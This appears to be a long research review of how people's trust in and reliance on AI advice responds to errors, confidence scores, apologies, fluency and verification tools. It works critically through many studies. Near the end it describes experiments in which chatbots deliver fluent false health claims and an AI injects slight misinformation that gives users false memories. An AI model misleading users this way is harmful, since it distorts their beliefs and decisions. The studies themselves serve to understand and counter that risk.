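Users can reasonably react less to a late error than to an early one, because by then they have more evidence that the system usually works. The Bayesian user from the earlier updating example would lower their estimate of an AI's accuracy by about 17 percentage points if the error followed one right answer, but by only 6 points if it followed 13 right answers.

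The same reasoning cannot explain why an early error would do lasting harm, because the order of the results does not affect the Bayesian user's final estimate. Kim and colleagues found a persistent loss of reliance, which therefore needs another explanation, such as a primacy effect or a user who stops collecting evidence.

### Size of the error and stakes

The size of an error affects whether its timing can matter. The minor errors in the experiment by Freel and colleagues barely changed trust, so their timing could make little difference. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, used a substantial error. Mesters suspects that many participants in the orange-pixel task did not notice the faulty recommendations, which could explain why timing had no detectable effect on reliance there.

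The meaning of a "large" error varies between experiments, however. A forecast can be far from the true value, but an image label is either right or wrong, so Freel and colleagues defined severity by how serious the false alarm seemed. On an example screen from their survey, participants read that an error is very minor, and such wording may account for part of the difference between severe and minor errors.

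The severity of an error also does not determine whether it does more harm early or late. Freel and colleagues cite one experiment in which a robot's failure damaged trust more when it came at the end of a task, and another in which severe errors damaged trust more when they came at the beginning.

Freel and colleagues also suggest that the stakes matter, because all their significant comparisons came from the military setting. But a significant result in one setting and a non-significant result in another do not show that the settings differ. A direct test of whether the combined effect of severity and timing depended on the setting was far from significant (F(3,348) = 0.65).

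Compared with seeing no error, a severe error at the end lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military setting and by 0.55 points in the social media setting. The social media drop had a p-value of 0.34 after correction for multiple comparisons, but it would have been about 0.003 without the correction. Trust probably fell in both settings, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

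Participants in both settings also had to imagine the consequences. Ebinger and colleagues made the risk somewhat more real by telling drivers that half their payment depended on how well they drove in heavy rain and poor visibility, while the car occasionally swerved slightly. Drivers trusted the car less in these conditions, watched the road more and took control more often. The early and late failures happened in a separate drive without the added risk, so the experiment does not show whether higher stakes change the effect of timing.

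### The hot stove effect

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) described how early failures can do lasting harm without any error in reasoning, which they called the *hot stove effect*. The name refers to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. They offered the effect as an alternative to the idea that people and organisations avoid risk and change because of their character.

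The effect occurs because people learn about a system mainly by using it. Someone who overestimates it keeps using it, sees it fail and lowers their opinion, but someone who underestimates it stops using it and never sees the successes that would have raised their opinion.

Suppose 100 people each ask three questions of a tool that is right 80% of the time, and each judges its accuracy by the share of right answers so far. About 51 people get three right answers and 38 get two. Both groups keep using the tool, and their estimates approach 80% as they see more answers. The other ten or so get at least two wrong answers and stop using it, so their estimates stay at 33% or lower.

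After the first three questions, the average estimate across all 100 people is 80%, which is exactly right. In the long run it falls to about 75%, because the people with the lowest estimates have left and stopped learning. Nobody has miscounted, and leaving was sensible for anyone who had a better alternative.

As in the earlier updating example, errors at the start are more likely to drive a user away than errors after many right answers. Unlike a user who stayed, someone who left after the third question will not notice if the company later improves the tool.

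Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to people who keep using an option but use it less when they think it is worse. In the example, a disappointed user might bring only one question in ten to the tool, and so ask ten more questions while a satisfied user asks a hundred. If eight of those ten answers are right, the disappointed user's estimate rises from 33% to 69%, still well below 80%.

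In most of the experiments on timing, this effect could hardly occur. Freel and colleagues' participants saw every image and its correct label whether or not they trusted the AI. Kahr and colleagues' participants received advice on all 14 cases, so even those who ignored it could see whether it looked sensible again. Their trust recovered quickly, as one would expect when people cannot avoid new evidence. Mesters' participants also saw a recommendation on every trial.

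The hot stove effect could have occurred in the driving simulator, because drivers could switch to manual control and so stop seeing how the automation performed, but their trust recovered anyway. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the effect cannot explain the persistent loss of reliance if people still saw the algorithm's predictions and the true outcomes after they stopped relying on it. In that case, a lasting bias becomes more likely.

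*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that people who saw the results of their predictions generally trusted an accurate AI more over time. But when they had trusted the AI and it did worse than they would have done alone, they trusted it less on the next task and their own accuracy fell. These analyses were exploratory, so something other than the drop in trust may have caused the lower accuracy.

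An experiment could separate the hot stove effect from a lasting bias by showing all participants the same early error and then letting only half of them stop seeing the AI's answers. If distrust lasted only in that half, missing later evidence about the AI would explain it. If it lasted equally in both halves, the cause would be a bias left by the first impression.

### A temporary fault at work

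Workers often have more freedom to ignore an algorithm than people in a laboratory do. Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Algorithm Dysfunction on Human-algorithm Collaboration*, studied a temporary algorithm malfunction in the logistics industry. During the malfunction, workers relied on the algorithm less, and their joint performance with it got worse. Some of the damage remained after the algorithm was working normally again.

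This result is closer to the persistent loss found by Kim and colleagues than to the full recovery found by Kahr and colleagues. The hot stove effect could be responsible, since a worker who overrides a recommendation may never learn how well it would have worked. But a prolonged fault also gives workers more reason for doubt than one bad answer, and they may reasonably fear that it will return. Du and colleagues did not compare an early fault with a late one, so their experiment shows that the harm can last, but not that timing causes it.

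Some of the drop in reliance may have been useful. Workers who had relied heavily on the algorithm before the fault became less prone to over-reliance and put more effort into evaluating and improving its recommendations. But performance was worse afterward, which should not have happened if workers had generally just returned to healthy caution, so at least some probably became too reluctant to use good advice.

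In her dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), Patricia Kahr examined people's use of AI over longer periods than most laboratory experiments do. In one study, people planned deliveries with an AI in four sessions over two weeks. Another consisted of interviews with logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years. Across all five studies, Kahr found that some first experiences anchored people's behaviour and led them to rely on the AI too much or too little for a time. Greater familiarity made people more tolerant of errors. Kahr warns that this tolerance is not always appropriate, because a system that keeps making mistakes may not deserve renewed trust.

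### Giving users more control

Kim and colleagues' second main finding suggests that giving people more control over how they use an algorithm's predictions could reduce the harm from early errors. One possible reason is that when the choice is all-or-nothing, even a small loss of trust can lead people to stop using the predictions entirely.

Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 100 coats, and an algorithm predicts 140. The manager gives the algorithm's prediction a weight of 55% before it makes an error and 45% afterwards. If the manager uses only the forecast with more weight, the order drops from 140 coats to 100. If the manager takes a weighted average of the two, the order drops only from 122 to 118. An early error is more likely than a late one to change an all-or-nothing choice because the algorithm has not yet built up a record of success.

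Earlier research also found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they have some control over it. In the three studies reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), people earned money for accurate forecasts and chose between their own predictions and an algorithm's. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. An Indiana University page about Antino Kim's research on the timing of errors, titled *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, reports that people who can adjust how much they depend on an AI are more satisfied and more willing to rely on it.

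The evidence that control removes the effect of timing is less consistent. Kahr and colleagues' participants made their own final judgement after seeing the advice, which seems to have given them considerable control, but early errors still reduced their reliance on the advice. Mesters' participants could also adjust their final answer, and timing had no detectable effect on how much weight they gave the advice.

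In *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, Tse, Hanaki and Mao had people forecast stock prices, showed them an algorithm's prediction, and let them choose any final forecast. People with little experience of the task relied, on average, about as much on algorithms that performed badly as on those that performed well. Freedom to adjust the advice may keep new users from abandoning a good system after one mistake, but they also need to know how accurate the system is to judge how much to adjust its advice.

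## Confident wrong answers and the recovery of trust

In most of the timing experiments, an error was simply a wrong answer. Many AI systems also show a confidence score, and users can come to rely on it as much as on the answers. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used a betting game to study what happens when the score is misleading.

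Each participant saw about 60 questions, one at a time, with an answer and a confidence score from a simulated AI. They judged whether the answer was right and staked between 0 and 10 cents on that judgement. They then learned whether the AI was right, and won or lost their stake. Dhuliawala and colleagues first tried real trivia questions, but some people looked up the answers to win more money. The researchers therefore had ChatGPT invent questions that sounded answerable but lacked a key fact, which left the confidence score as the main clue.

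In the ordinary part of the game, 70% of the answers were right. Right answers were shown with a confidence between 45% and 85%, and wrong ones with a confidence between 20% and 55%. Answers above 55% were always right, those below 45% were always wrong, and only those in between were uncertain. Dhuliawala and colleagues call these answers calibrated, although the word usually means that answers shown at 60% are right only 60% of the time. Someone who worked out the pattern would judge about 91% of the answers correctly. People who saw only ordinary answers judged 92% correctly in the last 20 questions.

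### What a bet reveals

Suppose the screen shows a confidence of 60%, and a participant bets 7 cents (the average in the group that saw only ordinary answers) that the answer is right and wins 7 cents. If such judgements are correct nine times in ten, a 7-cent bet earns 7 × 0.9 − 7 × 0.1 = 5.6 cents on average, and a 10-cent bet earns 8 cents. Someone who cared only about average winnings would bet the full 10 cents whenever a judgement seemed more likely right than wrong. Most people dislike losing money, so they bet less when they feel less sure, and Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the size of the bet as a sign of trust.

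The stake measures trust in the AI's confidence score more than trust in its answers. A participant who sees a confidence score of 25% and bets 8 cents that the answer is wrong has rejected the answer but relied heavily on the score.

### Five confident errors

One group of 30 people saw ten ordinary answers, then five wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence, and then 45 more ordinary answers. Their average bet was 5 cents, compared with 7 cents among the 39 people who saw only ordinary answers. They also judged fewer answers correctly, 78% against 89%. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared each person's bets before and after the five errors and found a drop of 1.4 cents.

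From the sixteenth question onwards, people who had seen the five confident errors earned 4.0 cents per question, while the comparison group earned 5.2. Over 45 questions, the errors reduced their earnings by 54 cents, on top of the money lost on the errors themselves.

Stakes did not recover before the game ended. The group that had seen five confident errors staked an average of 5.4 cents up to question 40 and 5.3 cents after it, while the comparison group's average rose from 6.6 to 6.8. The first group's judgement improved from 86% correct to 90%, so by the end they could read the scores almost as well as people who had never seen a confident error, but they still bet less. A rough calculation from these averages puts late earnings at 4.2 cents per question for the first group and 5.7 for the comparison group, and smaller stakes account for about 1.2 cents of that 1.5-cent gap.

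Sessions took 6.7 minutes on average, so the damage lasted about five minutes of continuous play. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that people often use real systems in bursts, and the time between uses might weaken strong feelings of trust or mistrust.

Other groups saw one, three, seven or nine confident errors in a row. The earnings below are counted from question 19, slightly later in the game than those above.

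| Confident errors | People | Change in stake | Stake after question 40 | Earnings per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | – | 6.8¢ | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 27 | −0.5¢ | 6.4¢ | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 39 | −0.8¢ | 5.9¢ | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 30 | −1.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 30 | −1.2¢ | 5.5¢ | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 30 | −0.9¢ | 5.8¢ | 2.9¢ |

The game shows the effect of an unbroken run of confident mistakes, but not that a single one does lasting harm, because the drop after one error could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Stakes fell no further beyond five errors, but earnings kept falling because people judged the answers less accurately. Those who had seen nine errors judged only 72% of answers correctly up to question 40. They may have learned to bet against confident answers and then had to unlearn it.

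Dhuliawala and colleagues also trained programs to predict how much people would bet. Guessing the same amount every time was off by 3.2 cents on average, and using only the current confidence score was hardly better, at 2.9 cents. Adding a summary of the person's earlier bets and results cut the error to 2.0 cents. Some of that improvement must come from personal habit, since a cautious person bets low throughout, but the result fits the idea that people interpret a confidence score based on their earlier experience.

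### Unsure but right

Another 40 people saw five right answers with a confidence of only 10% to 40%. Anyone who followed the confidence score would bet that these answers were wrong and lose the stake, just as they would by betting that a confident wrong answer was right. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore describe the two kinds of mistake as equivalent in payoff. But people were more forgiving of the low-confidence answers. They lowered their stakes less and went on to earn 4.2 cents per question.

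Dhuliawala and colleagues compare this with research showing that people were more sympathetic to underconfident others, but are cautious about applying that finding to machines. Habits from everyday life may also matter, since a person who believes a confident error may act on it, whereas doubting a correct answer usually wastes only the time it takes to look it up.

Another, simpler explanation is that the two kinds of mistake cost the same but are different evidence about the AI. After 15 questions, an average participant in the confident-error group had seen 7 right answers (47%), compared with 12 (80%) in the other group. Anyone keeping a rough count had good reason to think worse of the first AI. The confident errors were also slightly more extreme, with scores that missed the truth by 85 percentage points on average, compared with 75 for the unsure answers.

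The size of the difference is uncertain because Dhuliawala and colleagues compared each group with the people who saw only ordinary answers but did not compare the groups with each other. Later earnings differed by just 0.2 cents per question.

### Trivia and maths

To test whether mistrust of a chatbot spreads from one kind of task to another, Dhuliawala and colleagues gave 62 people a mix of labelled trivia and maths questions. Half saw confident errors only in trivia, and the other half only in maths.

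After the errors, users staked an average of 5.0 cents on the type of question that had gone wrong and 5.4 cents on the other type. Stakes had fallen by 0.94 cents on the first type and 0.53 cents on the second, so the loss of trust on the second was more than half as large. Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that a person can hold different mental models of one system for different types of question. Judging by these drops, the two models seem to overlap a good deal.

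Some spillover is reasonable, because if the same program produces every confidence score, bad scores in maths are a warning that its scores in trivia may be unreliable too. The warning is weaker when a product sends different tasks to different specialised models, but users usually can't see when this happens. The labels also made maths and trivia unusually easy to tell apart, since real conversations don't have them.

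People describe a similar pattern in their everyday use. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025), a qualitative study of 192 users, reports that hallucinations led users to adjust their trust to the context rather than become generally mistrustful. Their expectations, earlier experience and knowledge of the subject all influenced how they adjusted it. These are users' own accounts, and the betting game suggests that people may adjust their trust less selectively than they think.

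### Matching the wording to the confidence

The obvious remedy for misleading confidence is for models to express their confidence accurately. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025) measured two gaps between users and real language models. The first is the difference between users' confidence in an answer and the model's own. The second is the difference in how well users and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed when the experimenters reworded the models' explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence.

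This helps only to the extent that the model's internal confidence indicates whether its answer is correct. When a model has high confidence in a false answer, wording that accurately reflects that confidence will mislead users. The five confident errors imitated this situation. Designers therefore also need a way to recover users' trust after a mistake.

### Repairing trust after an error

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory trivia experiment tested three ways to repair trust. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 questions, with an error on the third. Each person received one of three aids: confidence scores, explanations of what the system could do, or a way to give feedback and exercise some control. Trust recovered far more slowly than ratings of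 each answer's reliability.

The three did equally well. Trust rose along a logarithmic curve in every group, quickly at first and then more slowly. On such a curve, going from one correct answer to two restores as much trust as going from eight to sixteen.

Equal results could mean that all three aids worked or that none did. Every participant received an aid, so there was no comparison group to show how trust would have recovered without one. With only about 23 people per aid, the experiment would probably have missed all but a large difference. Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may damage trust irrevocably, and participants' comments did express lasting distrust. But trust was still rising along a logarithmic curve at the last question, and no group saw a late error for comparison.

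Han and Ko's (2025) study of financial advice, *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, did include people who received no repair. In it, 294 South Korean adults with experience of investment funds made hypothetical decisions over three rounds. The advice was good in round one. In round two, about two-thirds learned that the recommended fund had lost money. Half of those then read an explanation citing causes such as a decline in biotech and global interest rates, with advice to spread investments more widely.

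Trust fell sharply after the error. Han and Ko report that explanations significantly improved the recovery (F(2,354) = 16.57), but average trust ended up nearly the same without them. On a seven-point scale, it rose from 4.50 in round one to 4.75 in round three among people who received an explanation, and from 4.55 to 4.73 among those who received none. It also rose from 4.60 to 4.88 among people who never saw an error, so the explanation did not cause the rise above the starting level.

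The two groups that saw the error gave almost the same ratings in rounds one and three, so nearly all of the reported effect must come from round two. If people read the explanation before giving their round-two ratings, it reduced the error's effect on those ratings. If they read it afterwards, as the description of the procedure implies, the groups already differed before the explanation could have had any effect. Either way, one more round of good advice had about the same effect as good advice plus an explanation.

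Han and Ko combined the results from all participants, half of whom also had a human adviser. The explanation's effect on trust did not detectably depend on who gave the advice. Its effect on people's intention to keep using the adviser did, though only just (F = 3.53), so the combined result may not describe the AI alone.

In *Apologizing artificial intelligence* (2026), people estimated weights or scored attractiveness with advice from an AI or a human expert, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, which summarises the research. The adviser was accurate at first and then made a large error. People then received either no apology, a simple apology, or an apology that gave a reason.

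A simple apology from the AI repaired neither people's confidence in its advice nor their reliance on it. People were also less forgiving of the AI than of the human expert. The weight they gave the advice fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the expert, on the measure used in the jail-time experiment. Giving a reason improved reliance in the weight task but not in the attractiveness task, and it had no significant effect on confidence.

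Han and Ko's participants saw another round of advice before their final ratings, so new evidence could rebuild trust with or without an explanation. In the apology experiments, by contrast, the researchers measured trust before and after the apology, so any change had to come mostly from the apology itself. A bare apology can do little to rebuild trust, because a good system and a bad one could both display the same sentence after every mistake, and users can't learn from it which kind they are using.

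An explanation of why an AI makes errors can help users learn where it is likely to fail. Suppose an AI is wrong on 5% of questions, and all its errors fall within one kind of question that makes up a tenth of the total. It is then wrong half the time on that kind and never on the rest. A user who learns this can go back to relying on the AI for nine questions in ten. But if the explanation is false, the user goes back to relying on the AI with no better idea of where it fails.

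### Who takes the blame

In the weight task, people also returned to the AI's advice more readily when the apology blamed an outside cause, such as images missing from the information people had given it, than when it blamed the AI's own limits. OwnYourAI attributes this to a belief that an AI's competence is fixed, which leads people to expect that a weakness it admits will persist. Han and Ko's explanations also blamed outside causes, so the two studies are more alike than their headline findings suggest.

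An older experiment, the 2022 online study *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, found the reverse. Its 37 participants thought agents that accepted the blame and apologised sincerely were more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors than agents that blamed others. The study was small, and it measured impressions of the agent, which can improve even when people take less of its advice.

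Other results fit this split between opinion and use. TU Dortmund, a German university, describes a 2026 experiment with 261 people in which human-like repairs and explanations restored stated trust about equally after a chatbot failed, but more people kept using the chatbot after an explanation. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of 162 people, reports that they generally preferred apologies that explained the error to routine or empathic ones.

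The effect of an apology also depends on what people believe about the machine. In a 2023 study, *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, a robot's apologies and denials both worked better on people who believed it had more conscious experience. This suggests that these people were responding to the robot as a social partner rather than to any information in the apology. Such differences may help explain why Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) found mixed effects on trust in their review of the field, *AI Apology*.

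### When slow recovery makes sense

Slow recovery can be a reasonable response to evidence, depending on what the user believed beforehand. The Bayesian user from the earlier examples, who starts with no opinion, puts an AI's accuracy at 75% after two right answers. An error on the third question lowers the estimate to 60%, and three more right answers bring it back to 75%.

Now take a user who starts out expecting 95% accuracy and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from 20 earlier observations, written Beta(19,1). After two right answers, the estimate is 21/22, or 95.5%. An error lowers it to 21/23, or 91.3%. A mistake takes more right answers to cancel when the system's record is better, and in this case it takes 21. Martell and colleagues' participants saw only 17 answers after the error.

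High expectations of this kind justify a slow recovery of trust, but only after a small drop. A large drop followed by a slow recovery needs another explanation. One candidate is the expectation that a machine will make no mistakes, which Han and Ko call the perfect automation schema. Suppose a user thinks there is a 90% chance that an AI is never wrong and a 10% chance that it is right 80% of the time. The user then expects it to be right 98% of the time. One error rules out the first possibility, so the estimate falls to 80% and stays there however many right answers follow. This revision follows correctly from the user's initial beliefs, but the user was wrong to think a perfect AI likely.

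The payoffs also matter. In the betting game, a correct judgement won as much as a wrong one lost, so betting cautiously meant earning less on average. Even someone who expected one answer in ten to be another confident error would have judged about 82% of answers correctly by following the scores, and would have earned the most by staking the full 10 cents.

When a doctor uses an AI to look for cancer, a missed tumour does far more harm than a second look at a scan. If a wrong answer does 15 times as much harm as a right one does good, relying on the AI is worthwhile only when it is right more than 15 times in 16, or about 94% of the time. The user with the high expectations would stop relying on it when their estimate of its accuracy was 91.3%, and would need nine more right answers to reach the break-even point. Those answers count as evidence only if the user can tell that they were right.

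## Wrong answers that users do not notice

Unlike participants in the betting game, people who ask a chatbot a question often don't learn whether the answer was right, so they may count an error as one more success.

How accurate an AI looks therefore depends on how many of its errors the user notices. If the user notices a share *d* of the errors and counts every other answer as right, an AI with true accuracy *a* appears to have accuracy 1 − *d*(1 − *a*). An AI that is right 80% of the time appears to be 98% accurate if the user notices one error in ten. A better AI that is right 95% of the time appears to be only 97.5% accurate if the user notices half of its errors. Asking more questions only makes the user surer of the wrong figure.

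### Six questions about films

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on what people do when an AI gives them wrong answers that are hard to recognise. The 3,132 participants all answered the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the animal on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*. They could always leave an answer blank or write that they didn't know.

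The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that a language model would tend to invent an answer. They also used a fairly weak model, Step 3.5 Flash, which got almost everything wrong. In experiment 1a, some participants could send each question to the live model, which failed to respond to about 10% of requests. From experiment 1b onwards, participants saw one of three stored replies instead. They had to request the reply in every experiment except the last, where it appeared automatically.

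In experiments 2, 3 and 4, some participants also earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer.

| Experiment | Money at stake | "Don't know" without AI | "Don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
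| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With no money at stake, people without the AI declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the time, while people with it declined at most 6% of the time. The 17% comes from experiment 2, in which participants rated their confidence after every question. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the ratings encouraged guessing, so they dropped them from the later experiments.

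Accuracy fell from 27.5% without the AI to 9.2% with it when no money was at stake. In each experiment the drop was between 0.8 and 1 standard deviation, nearly twice the effect of order in the first kitchen-video experiment.

The AI's wrong answers replaced right answers as well as "don't knows". In experiment 4, with no money at stake, people without the AI gave about 35 "don't knows", 27 right answers and 38 wrong answers per 100 responses. People with the AI gave about 1 "don't know", 7 right answers and 92 wrong answers. Of the 54 extra wrong answers, about 34 replaced a "don't know" and 20 replaced a right answer.

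Many participants seem to have copied the replies they saw. Under the researchers' scoring rules, one or two of the 18 stored replies would have counted as right. One said the turtle in the film *Momo* was green, which was acceptable. Another, which may also have counted, gave the football team white shirts with blue trim instead of white and red. Someone who copied every reply would therefore have scored between 6% and 11%, and participants in experiment 4 scored 7%.

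### Confidence and money

Participants in Experiment 2 showed little suspicion of the AI's wrong answers. Without the AI and with no money at stake, they rated their confidence at an average of 29.6 out of 100 and got 28% of the answers right. With the AI, their average confidence was 75.9, but they got only 10% right. Confidence rose by about 1.7 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. The ratings were not probabilities, so the close match between confidence and accuracy without the AI may be partly luck.

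High confidence can explain why putting money at stake did so little to bring back "don't know" answers. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, so the penalty for errors gives people no reason to withhold a wrong answer they believe. When money was at stake, people with the AI had an average confidence of 73.5. If they took that as a 73.5% chance of being right, they expected to earn 4.7 cents per answer. Only about 18% of the answers they gave were right, so they stood to lose about 6.5 cents per answer.

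People were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. In experiment 3, they asked for the AI's advice on 4.5 of the six questions with money at stake and 5.3 without. In experiment 4, where everyone saw the advice, money raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14%. Some participants may have looked up the answers, as people did in an early version of the betting game, but Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether they did.

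The researchers had predicted that money would make people say "don't know" more often, and that having an AI would weaken this effect. They found no such weakening in any of the three experiments. The AI greatly reduced "don't know" responses whether or not money was at stake.

### Was following the AI unreasonable?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in "don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, because the AI's advice was usually wrong. But participants had no way of knowing that. Researchers had given them the tool, and many had probably found chatbots reliable on simple factual questions. Three stronger models that the researchers tried, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were often right on five of the six questions. It was reasonable, though mistaken, for a participant to expect similar accuracy from the tool in the study.

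The drop in right answers when people used the AI is better evidence of excessive trust, because someone who remembers red and white shirts has a reason to doubt a chatbot that describes yellow ones. But this evidence is also mixed, since some of the right answers given without the AI must have been lucky guesses. For example, people can guess that a turtle is green without having seen *Momo*.

The experiments also can't show that people defer to an AI more than to another source, because nobody received the same wrong answers from a person or a search engine. Marcoccia and colleagues point to earlier research in which people moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view. In such studies, including the jail-time experiment, people usually give their own estimate before they see any advice, whereas many of the film participants had no answer of their own.

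It is also unknown whether people would stop answering "don't know" as readily with an AI that is usually right, or on subjects where errors have serious consequences. Misleading advice can do harm outside film trivia. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading AI explanations made 111 novice medical students worse at diagnosis.

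### Why fluent errors pass for knowledge

People can often see that an answer is well written without being able to tell whether it is accurate. When a person wrote the answer, good writing can be a useful clue to accuracy, because people who don't know the answer tend to hesitate or be vague. But a language model can write just as smoothly when it is guessing, and several current models guess on about half or more of the questions they fail to answer correctly.

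Suppose someone who knows a subject gives a fluent answer 90% of the time, and someone who is guessing does so 30% of the time. If both are equally likely at the outset, a fluent answer raises the chance that the speaker knows the subject from 50% to 75%. If a chatbot's answers are fluent 99% of the time whether they are right or wrong, fluency is no evidence that an answer is right, and a 50% chance of its being right should stay at 50%. A user who judges a chatbot's fluency as they would a person's will believe the chatbot too readily.

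Marcoccia and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. They use the word *epistemia* for the tendency to accept an AI's output because it sounds plausible, without checking it. Their experiments don't test this explanation, because all the stored replies were fluent. The researchers acknowledge that participants may instead have trusted the AI, or found it easier to commit to an answer once they had seen one. Giving some participants the same wrong answers in clumsy or hesitant wording would help to separate these explanations.

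*ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, from Radboud University in the Netherlands, reports that people rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct information.

People can notice every error a fluent chatbot makes, mark it down for them, and still rate it as highly as a curt, accurate one. Suppose a curt, inaccurate chatbot scores 3 out of 7, and fluency and accuracy each add one point. The fluent chatbot that makes things up and the curt, accurate one would then both score 4. The result shows that good writing can make up for false content in people's ratings. To find out whether it also hides the errors, researchers would have to ask people which statements were false.

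*Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study in which participants could not tell whether a doctor or an AI had written a medical answer. They rated the AI's high-accuracy answers best, so they seem to have noticed some difference in quality between its good and bad answers. But they still rated its low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers.

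People who rate someone else's exchange with a chatbot may also behave differently from people who use a chatbot themselves. Raters could be more critical because their only job is to judge the answer, while users want to get on with a task. But users can ask follow-up questions or discover the error when they act on the advice.

The film experiments avoid part of this problem, because participants had to produce their own answers. With no money at stake, they rarely said "don't know", whether they had asked for the advice (2% in experiment 3) or it had appeared without their asking (1% in experiment 4). Taking part in a conversation doesn't seem to protect people from small errors either. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI inserted slight misinformation into its conversations with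 users, who then formed more false memories and kept fewer correct ones.

### A conversational manner

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a chatbot's manner affects belief in false health information. Their 477 participants thought they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each chose a sample question from a list, and the assistant's reply contained false claims, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

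According to an article in the Russian newspaper Век, *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), some participants used a highly conversational version of a chatbot and others used a plainer one. The conversational version greeted people, made small talk, referred back to earlier details and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if typing. The dialogue followed a script, so the researchers controlled what everyone read.

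McVerry (2026), writing for Penn State University, reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that participants found the information more credible when it came from the conversational version. This does not show that most of them believed the claim about ginger, because a claim can become more credible while most people still think it is false.

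Liao and Sundar attribute the extra trust to a weakening of the *negative machine heuristic*, the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. The conversational version made people less likely to assume this about the assistant, and people who assumed it less trusted the assistant more. The conversational version did not make the assistant seem more accurate or objective. A friendly manner may therefore work differently from fluent writing, by removing a reason for distrust without making the assistant seem more knowledgeable.

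This explanation is less certain than the effect. Liao and Sundar assigned the chatbot's manner at random, but they could only measure how mechanical it seemed to people. Some people may have called it less mechanical because they already trusted it.

A pleasant style doesn't always make errors harder to notice. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot made them modestly better at detecting its false statements. Politeness is only one part of a conversational manner, and Liao and Sundar changed several features at once, so their experiment can't show whether the small talk, the memory for details or the simulated typing caused the effect.

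### How often people check

Liao and Sundar also divided participants by whether they could check the assistant's claims. One group had no way to check, and a second saw only a cue. A third could not continue until they clicked a button that checked the information, and a fourth could skip the button. The two news accounts describe the cue differently, McVerry as a small icon warning that the information might be wrong and Век as a checking button that didn't work.

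The cue made little difference to trust. People who checked found the information less credible and trusted the assistant less. Those who chose to click may have been more doubtful from the start, so the results from the group that had to click are better evidence that checking itself reduced belief.

The experiment can't show whether checking helps people tell true claims from false ones, because it tested the button only with an assistant that gave false information. A button that cast doubt on every claim would have lowered trust in the same way, but it would also make people distrust good medical advice. A fuller test would mix true and false claims and measure how often people accepted each kind.

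Of the 122 people who were free to choose, 61 checked (50%, plus or minus about nine percentage points). Checking is probably less common in everyday use, because these participants had a button in front of them and believed they were testing a new product. Someone reading a chatbot's answer at home usually has to open another page and search for a reliable source.

An average checking rate of one in two can also result from very different habits. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 10% of health questions and that checking exposes every error. If each user checks a random half of the answers, the chatbot will look about 95% accurate to everyone. If half the users check everything and the other half check nothing, it will look 90% accurate to those who check and perfect to those who don't. Liao and Sundar's participants had only one chance to check, so their choices can't show which pattern is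 closer to real life.

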